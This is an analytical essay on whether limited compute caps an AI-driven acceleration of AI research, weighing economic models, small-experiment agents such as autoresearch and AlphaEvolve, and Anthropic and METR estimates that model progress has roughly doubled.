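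### Can the same chips provide more experiments?

Davidson gives several reasons to expect a higher ρ in AI research than in factories. Economists usually observe ratios of labour to capital that vary only about twofold, while automation could multiply research labour a thousandfold. Their data also show the effect of adding workers, but not of making workers smarter or faster. In a survey that Forethought cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher. The median answer was six times.

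Estimates over longer periods also put ρ closer to 0. The economist Charles Jones suggested that companies need time to invent methods that suit a new balance of labour and capital. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might do this within days or weeks. That may be too optimistic, because developing new research methods could also require experiments. These arguments weaken the case for a low ceiling, but they give less support to a high one, since nobody has tested the formula over a thousandfold change in either direction.

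Davidson's most important objection is that when algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can train twice as many models of a given ability on the same chips. Both inputs in the Whitfill and Wu model then grow with A. If they grow at the same rate, research effort F also grows in proportion to A. The condition for unlimited acceleration then becomes φ + λ > 1 whatever the value of σ, so it would no longer matter whether labour can replace compute.

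This argument works only if experiments at a fixed level of ability remain useful. If experiments must be near the frontier, efficiency gains do not help, because the developer uses the same gains to train a more powerful frontier model. In the formula for E, better algorithms raise the value of research compute and training compute equally, so their effect cancels out.

Davidson answers that researchers may learn to extrapolate from ever smaller fractions of a full run, which would raise x. He also argues that the number of near-frontier experiments the world had enough AI chips to run fell over the past decade, because training runs grew much faster than the chip supply. If the number of those experiments had limited progress in algorithms, that progress should have slowed, but it did not.

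The number of frontier-sized runs that the world's AI chips could support may have fallen a lot. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute for leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and the total supply of AI chips 3.3-fold a year. If both rates had held for ten years, the number of possible runs would have fallen by a factor of 7 to 64. This is only a rough guide, because the estimate for chips covers only recent years.

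One reply to Davidson is that experiments take place inside companies, and the number each company can run may have stayed the same. Whether a model costs $1 million or $100 million, a developer that spends half that amount on tests at 0.1% of full scale can run 500 of them. Davidson doubts that companies kept up in this way. He thinks, though not confidently, that OpenAI's largest runs took far less than 10% of its compute in 2015 and take a larger share now. OpenAI's total computing capacity grew 3.7-fold in 2024, only slightly less than the usual growth in training runs. If that is typical, the number of such experiments OpenAI could run has changed little from year to year.

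The worldwide number matters more if companies learn from each other. They shared more results in 2015 than they do now, so a company today probably depends more on its own experiments. Steady progress is also ambiguous evidence. Over the same period, companies hired many more researchers, who may have made up for missing experiments, and that would support Davidson. But if much of the progress came from methods that improve with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, larger training runs could have hidden a slowdown in the discovery of other improvements.

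*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) similarly concludes that the limited data suggest AI cannot drive an intelligence explosion through software alone if experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier runs. It is unclear whether they have to.

### How much faster do researchers expect to go?

Davidson also thinks the low ceilings are implausible in themselves. With unlimited superintelligent researchers, a laboratory could do smaller experiments, stop bad ones early, make all its software more efficient and come up with much better ideas. He considers a ceiling below 10 times today's pace implausible and one below 30 times doubtful, so he expects ρ to lie between −0.2 and 0. He concedes that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

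His conclusion rests on judgement and conversations with researchers, but a small survey offers a rough check. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) reports five researchers' estimates of the effect of replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Their estimates for overall progress ranged from 2 to 20 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 5. If half of AI progress comes from software, that mean implies software progress would be 10 times as fast. When they estimated each source of improvement separately, the total came to 28 times.

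In the production function with equal weights, 900 times the labour makes research 10 times as fast at ρ = −0.2 and 30 times as fast at ρ = 0. The survey answers therefore fit Davidson's preferred range. But they are weak evidence about ρ, because the five respondents were guessing about a situation that none of them has experienced, and the gap between their two sets of answers covers his whole range.

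The same Forethought paper uses a model with σ = 1, which has no ceiling, and estimates that full automation would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. One of its calculations assumes that labour has half the weight and that additional parallel researchers are less useful than faster ones:

30^(0.5 × 0.6) × 30^0.5 ≈ 15.

If labour had a weight of 0.3, as the spending of MiniMax and Z.ai suggests, the result would be about 5. A large role for compute can therefore greatly reduce the gain from automation, even without a ceiling.

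By contrast, researchers interviewed for the AI 2027 forecast, a scenario of rapid AI progress, thought they would work 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. In a model with σ = 1, this gives compute a weight of about 0.22, much less than its share of spending. Either the researchers underestimate how much they depend on compute, or companies spend more on it than its contribution to research justifies, perhaps because it is easier to buy chips than to hire good researchers.

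Davidson also objects that the production function treats research as a chain only as strong as its weakest link. A laboratory may have several ways to improve its models, such as better training data or better tools for a finished model, and it needs only one that does not depend on large experiments. For example, the post-training gains of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash came almost entirely from better tasks and practice environments. It is less clear whether this approach can produce large gains for long without a better base model.

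Davidson puts the chance of a very fast software-driven acceleration at 10% to 40%, even with compute bottlenecks. He defines this as effective training compute (compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms) growing at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. He expects the difference between ρ = −0.2 and ρ = 0 to matter little until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. Under his formula it matters earlier, because with 1,000 times the labour, research would be 10 times as fast if ρ = −0.2 and 32 times as fast if ρ = 0.

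### The slow corporation

Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland, whom Forethought credits with the idea, reverse the question and ask how much slower research would be with fewer and slower researchers. They compare three imaginary companies that each have a total of 10 million H100-years of compute.

| | Slow company | Normal company | Automated company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
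| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality | Median at a leading AI company | Similar to today's leading companies | World's 100 best |
| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

The automated company represents a year in which AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. To them, the year feels like 50 years, but their chips seem to run at a fiftieth of normal speed. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that the normal company could match the slow company's entire output in at most a tenth of its year. If adding labour raises productivity by the same factor as removing it lowers productivity, the automated company should be at least 10 times as productive as the normal one. Their best guess is about 20 times.

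People who believe in compute bottlenecks deny that symmetry. The slow company has about 250 times less labour than the normal one and the same compute. At ρ = −0.4 with equal weights, its progress would be 57 times slower, while 250 times more labour would make progress only 4.4 times faster. At ρ = 0 the factor is 16 in both directions. The thought experiment therefore supports a large speed-up only if one already thinks ρ is close to 0.

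The defence is that today's balance of labour and compute does not seem special. Aliens who thought 50 times as slowly as people could also claim that more labour would hardly help them, and they would be wrong. Compute used in AI research has also grown by more than seven orders of magnitude since 2012. If ρ were strongly negative, a shortage of researchers should have made most of that compute useless, but it did not.

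Davidson accepts this as a strong argument against a production function that uses raw compute as an input. The argument is weaker if the input is the number of near-frontier experiments, which did not grow in the same way. The history of AI therefore provides little evidence about what happens when researchers become plentiful but large experiments do not.

Other critics point out that laboratories have adapted to their current balance of researchers, chips and time. A company suddenly given 625,000 chips per researcher and one week to use them would waste most of them, since its methods assume more people and longer training runs. If it had always worked under those conditions, it would have automated its experiments and designed training runs that finish in a day. The slow company would then do better than it first seems, and the corresponding estimate for the automated company should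 be lower. A thousand AI research groups might also repeat the same few discoveries, although Greenblatt and Lifland's automated company also gains from speed and skill, which do not cause such duplication.

A developer could also run more near-frontier experiments by planning a smaller final training run. If that run used 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 10²⁸, the same research compute would allow 1,000 times as many experiments of any given relative size. By one estimate, the developer would need a little over four years' worth of progress in algorithms to make up for the smaller run. Automated researchers might make that progress quickly if they could work much faster at the smaller scale.

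This plan would fail if the important discoveries need large models. Researchers could hardly have developed today's reasoning models with experiments on models the size of GPT-2, which were too weak to learn from such training. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help only until A equals T. After that, capability stays at T² until the developer trains with more compute, however many researchers it has.

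### Measuring the trade-off directly

Anson Ho of Epoch AI and Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that researchers would learn little more from historical data and should run experiments. They suggested randomly assigning researchers different amounts of compute and comparing how many improvements each group finds. They also want more tests of whether methods that work in small runs still work in large ones, and experiments that separate the effect of better data from that of better algorithms.

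Their own estimates show why compute matters. They estimated r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when research inputs double. If r is above 1, progress can speed itself up. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* quotes their central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. These estimates assume that all the inputs grow. If compute is fixed and has two thirds of the weight, and σ is 1, the return to labour alone is a third as large, or 0.4 to 0.6, and progress would slow down.

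In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether AI progress is already sustaining itself. They measured ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They estimate that tripling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about 7 points. They also assume that tripling research effort eventually triples algorithmic efficiency, because both have recently tripled each year. For progress to sustain itself, a gain of 7 points must therefore at least triple research effort, which is about 15% per point (1/6.5 on the logarithmic scale).

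The actual figure is probably lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, it grew by about 9% per point (ln 4 / 16). Reaching the threshold would have required a rise of about 12-fold.

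Even 9% is probably too high, because engineers tend to overestimate such gains and labour is only part of research. If labour had a weight of 0.3 and experimental compute did not change, a fourfold gain in labour would raise research effort by only about 52%, or 2.6% per point. However, Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithms become 10 times as efficient each year, rather than three times. With that estimate and the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls to about 7%, which is below the 9%. They expect the benefit per point to keep rising as models improve, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

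Developers could remove much of this uncertainty by publishing more data. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to disclose what they spend on experimental compute, by area and over time, and on running AI systems for research, for which no public data exist. They also ask for the training compute of models since 2024, separate staff numbers for researchers and engineers, and estimates of algorithmic efficiency at several scales. Yearly figures for experimental compute would fix the main fault in Whitfill and Wu's data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) examines only when AI labour can replace human labour and leaves the full role of compute to future research.

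To measure σ, Cunningham and colleagues would prefer to randomly vary how much labour and experimental compute teams get, though they acknowledge that this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to vary AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The survey would probably reveal little about the ceiling, because managers could not distinguish the effects of doubling the number of researchers. With equal weights, doubling speeds up research by 38% at ρ = −0.4 and by 41% at ρ = 0. With 100 times the labour, the pace would be 3.9 times today's at ρ = −0.4 and 10 times at ρ = 0. A developer could test for a difference that large by giving one team 100 times as many AI agents as another with the same chips. The developer would still have to include the resulting improvements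 in a large run to find out whether they hold at full scale.

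## Interviews and field data: what automating small experiments has changed so far

No developer has published an experiment of that kind. The closest evidence comes from interviews with researchers, public tests in which AI agents ran small experiments by themselves, and figures on research at Anthropic. AI now does much of Anthropic's research work, and the company's models seem to improve about twice as fast as before. Large training runs may be why progress hasn't sped up more, but there are several other possible explanations.

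### What five researchers expected in 2024

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes March 2024 interviews in which five current or former employees of leading AI companies estimated that full automation would make AI progress 2 to 20 times as fast. The interviewers told them to assume that the 30 fast AI copies of each colleague had their own chips, and that the supply of chips for experiments and training kept growing as usual.

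Most of the researchers thought the main limit would be the time experiments take to run. One said experiments were already queuing for chips. Another pointed to fields such as robotics, which need data from the physical world. A large workforce of AI copies might also slow down if they had to keep reviewing one another's code.

The researchers interviewed expected automation to help small experiments more than large ones. The main constraint on a small experiment is usually the time it takes to write the code, and researchers fix most bugs in small runs before they start a large one. But they disagreed about how far small experiments could replace large ones. One warned that some methods work only in large models. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2.

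| Researcher | Expected speed-up of AI progress | Speed-up of experiments from using smaller scales wherever possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times for the next three years' worth of progress, 2 to 2.5 for ten years' worth | 5% |
| 2 | 3.3 times for five years' worth | More than from removing all bugs (1.5 to 2 times) |
| 3 | 20 times for 60 years' worth | 10 times |
| 4 | 10 times for three years' worth, 2.5 to 3.3 for ten years' worth | "massively speeds things up" |
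| 5 | 3 times for three years' worth, 5 to 10 for ten years' worth | 15% to 20% |

The answers are rough. Researcher 5's estimates for the four improvements to experiments that the interviewers listed multiply to about 1.5 at most, yet the same researcher expected progress to be 3 to 10 times as fast. The interviewers found the five researchers through their own contacts and thought them most representative of researchers who expect fast progress.

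### An agent that runs small experiments by itself

In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, the most direct public test of automated small experiments. An AI agent receives the code that trains a small language model and one measure of success, the model's loss on text kept out of training. The agent edits the code, trains the model for up to five minutes and checks the loss. If the loss has fallen, the agent builds on the change. Otherwise it discards the change and tries another.

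In two days the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, according to Fortune (2026). Karpathy then applied all 20 to a model with 24 layers instead of 12. The time needed to train it to the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019, fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80 (The Bitcoin Street Journal, *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat’s leaderboard time via autoresearch*, 2026), so the improvements carried over to the deeper model, at least as a group. In a separate run on a larger setup, the agent kept 29 of 276 changes, according to Garry's List. A later version of the model trained in 1.65 hours, and Apidog credits autoresearch with that gain too.

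Together, the 20 improvements made training only about 12% faster, an average of about 0.6% each. Some corrected oversights, such as a missing scaling factor in the attention mechanism. Fixing these was useful, especially since Karpathy had thought the code was already well tuned, but a codebase contains a limited number of such mistakes.

The larger model was also tiny by frontier standards. If it trained on eight H100s, the 1.80 hours amount to about 14 chip-hours, compared with 1.05 million for the largest Olmo 3 pre-training run. The agent also keeps only changes that help within five minutes, so it would discard any method that starts out worse but overtakes the others at scale.

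People have found more valuable improvements in experiments of this size. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model as fast as possible on eight H100s, contributors cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 between May 2024 and March 2026. One of their inventions, Muon, is a rule for adjusting a model's parameters that was later used to train the much larger GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. Four of the 77 records are credited to an AI agent alongside a person. One of those agents noticed that a setting in the software had had no effect for months. Nobody has published how many failed attempts preceded the four records, so they are weak evidence of how agents compare with people.

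### When the small result holds at full scale

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose programs and automatic tests score them, has contributed directly to frontier training. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had made one of the calculations used to train Gemini 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. That calculation must therefore have taken up about 5% of the training time, which is the most that speeding it up could have saved.

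This gain needed no full-scale trial. A faster program for the same calculation gives the same answer, so engineers can check it in minutes and be nearly certain it will work in the final run. In the selection model from drug research, r is close to 1 for this kind of change. Changes to the training method or the data are harder to check because they alter what the model learns.

*When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 account of its own automation, describes giving a team of agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% in 800 hours of combined working time, at a cost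 of about $18,000. But the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic releases, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

### How much of Anthropic's research AI does

Anthropic has published more figures on automated research than other developers, though it produced most of them itself.

| Measure | Result | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code written by Claude | From low single digits before February 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 | Anthropic |
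| Code merged per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic |
| Speed-up of a small training program | About 3 times in May 2025, about 52 times in April 2026 | Anthropic |
| Share of AI research that Claude "leads" | From under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August | Claude models, using Anthropic's records |
| Output compared with working without AI | 4 times in March 2026, 12 times in October | Staff estimates |
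| Improvement of models compared with the earlier trend | 1.9 times since October 2025 | METR, using Anthropic's data |

Anthropic warns that the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines regardless of quality. The 52-fold speed-up comes from a test in which Claude rewrites a small model's training code to run faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up on the same code. The size of the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the original code is, so the test result does not mean that Anthropic can train its own models 52 times as fast.

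Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Claude "leads" a task if it can complete most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborates on more than 90% of the research work, meaning that it does large portions under close direction. It does none of the measured work fully autonomously. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic calculated these shares from about 15,000 tasks in its internal records for July 2026, which Claude models studied and rated. Nobody outside the company has checked the ratings, though they may be fair.

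Even if the 26% figure is correct, we could infer little from it about the pace of research. If 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74).

The staff estimates are even weaker evidence. The fourfold figure for March is the median answer in a poll of 130 research team members. By October, those using the most capable internal model put the figure at around 12 times, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR collected the later answers from informal polls and treats them as very weak evidence. Respondents answered quickly, and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount.

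### Has progress doubled?

Anthropic was slower to claim that AI had sped up progress itself. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company said AI made its research significantly faster, but probably not twice as fast. In the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which sets out the model's test results, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling attributable to AI. It put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in that card, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In the card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, it raised the estimate to 1.7.

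In November, METR published a higher estimate in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on benchmark scores, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judges that the rate of progress has roughly doubled on well-defined tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

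METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that staff told METR that research advances mainly with AI as an assistant, not through its independent contributions.

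The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible reasons for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make the recent rise look too steep, or other developers may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

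The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speed-up. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that the narrow abilities such tasks test could improve much faster than the broader ones that matter for most economic work.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic did not pay METR, but it had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a statement by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defending the removals. He said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, and that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

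Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress, which is roughly a doubling that AI plausibly caused. In documents for its stock-market listing, the company said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company already has. She works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted report.

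Clinical trials have prevented automation from speeding up drug development, but if these estimates are roughly right, frontier training runs have not done the same to AI progress. Still, a doubling in the pace of progress is small compared with the increase staff report in their own output, and a lower estimate, such as 1.4 times, makes the gap larger.

### Why progress has risen less than activity

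Scarce compute could explain the difference even if staff estimate their output correctly. Suppose half of normal progress comes from better software and half from growing compute, and that AI caused 80% of the acceleration to 1.9 times the normal rate. Software research would then have to be about 2.4 times as fast as before. With 12 times the labour and the same experimental compute, the production function with equal weights and ρ = −0.4 gives 2.6 times. If ρ = 0, it gives 2.4 times with only six times the labour. The same rate of progress is therefore consistent with either a strong compute limit and accurate staff estimates, or a weaker limit and staff who overstate their output twofold.

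METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in compute, data or algorithms that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. However, it changed its mind several times during the study and has little confidence in this conclusion. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as thezvi notes. Even if no bottleneck stops progress, a shortage of chips could still slow it.

Weak research judgement may limit what agents can do alone. In its June account, Anthropic says Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is still much worse at choosing goals. In the project on weak supervisors, for example, people chose the problem. An agent with this weakness could run many experiments without making much progress.

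Earlier agents had a similar weakness. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared AI agents with human experts on seven research engineering tasks. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, divided among several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agents. The agents submitted solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts, but most were no better than the starting point. Today's models are far more capable, so the results are mainly useful as a warning against judging research by the number of experiments.

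Anthropic has tested judgement more directly by asking models to suggest the next step at 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. A Claude model that was given the outcome of the work rated Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice in 64% of cases, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. Models therefore seem useful for catching mistakes but still worse than good researchers at choosing a direction.

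Human attention is the limit with the best direct evidence. Anthropic says people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes an October 2026 Anthropic study in which agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. If people answered at once, a typical session would finish about five times as fast. Setting up and supervising AI systems rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. In some teams, reading everything Claude produces could take more than half the working week, according to *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026).

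A queue for review would be a different limit from the one in drug development. A company can shorten it by trusting the agents more, using other models as reviewers or hiring more people, without doing more large training runs. But faster review would send more ideas to the next stage, where they might have to wait for chips.

Delay probably explains part of the difference too. An improvement cannot appear in benchmark scores until a developer has trained a model with it. METR's estimate was higher than the Haiku 5.5 card's because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. According to The Indian Express, three such models finished training between July and October 2026. It is unclear whether each had its own pre-training run or only new post-training, but either way the wait between models was only weeks or months. An improvement that misses one model can go into the next,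 so delay alone is unlikely to keep a twelvefold speed-up out of benchmark scores for long.

The simplest explanation is that the measures of activity are inflated. Agents write code that nobody would have paid a person to write, and staff count work they would not have done without AI. Some of this extra work is valuable. In April 2026, for instance, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The supervising engineer thought this would have taken a person four years. But fewer software errors do not necessarily make the next model better.

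### Data that could separate the explanations

*When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence is not enough to measure automated AI research and depends almost entirely on what companies choose to publish. A company could test each explanation against its own records or with a small experiment.

| Explanation | What a company should find if it is right |
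|---|---|
| Scarce compute | Experiments wait for chips, and extra chips help a team more than extra agents do |
| Weak research judgement | Agents achieve much more when good researchers choose their experiments |
| Human review | Finished work waits for people, and faster review produces more working improvements |
| Delay | Tested improvements accumulate between large runs, and each new model gains from the backlog |
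| Exaggerated activity | Code and experiments multiply, but the number of improvements that work in larger models does not |

Several explanations could be right at once, so a company would learn most by varying the number of chips, agents and reviewers separately. Simply comparing teams would be misleading, because the teams with the most promising projects may also get the most of all three.

To find out whether large runs are the limit, a developer would also need to track individual ideas. It could record who or what proposed each change, its measured gain at three sizes, how long it waited for a larger test, and whether it helped in the final model. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish a simpler figure, the share of technical advances that AI produced. The full record would be more useful because it would show whether agents' ideas fail more often than people's when tested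 at scale, and whether good ideas wait longer for chips or for someone to look at them. McCandlish said in November that Anthropic would, within weeks, publish its own analysis of how fast it is progressing.
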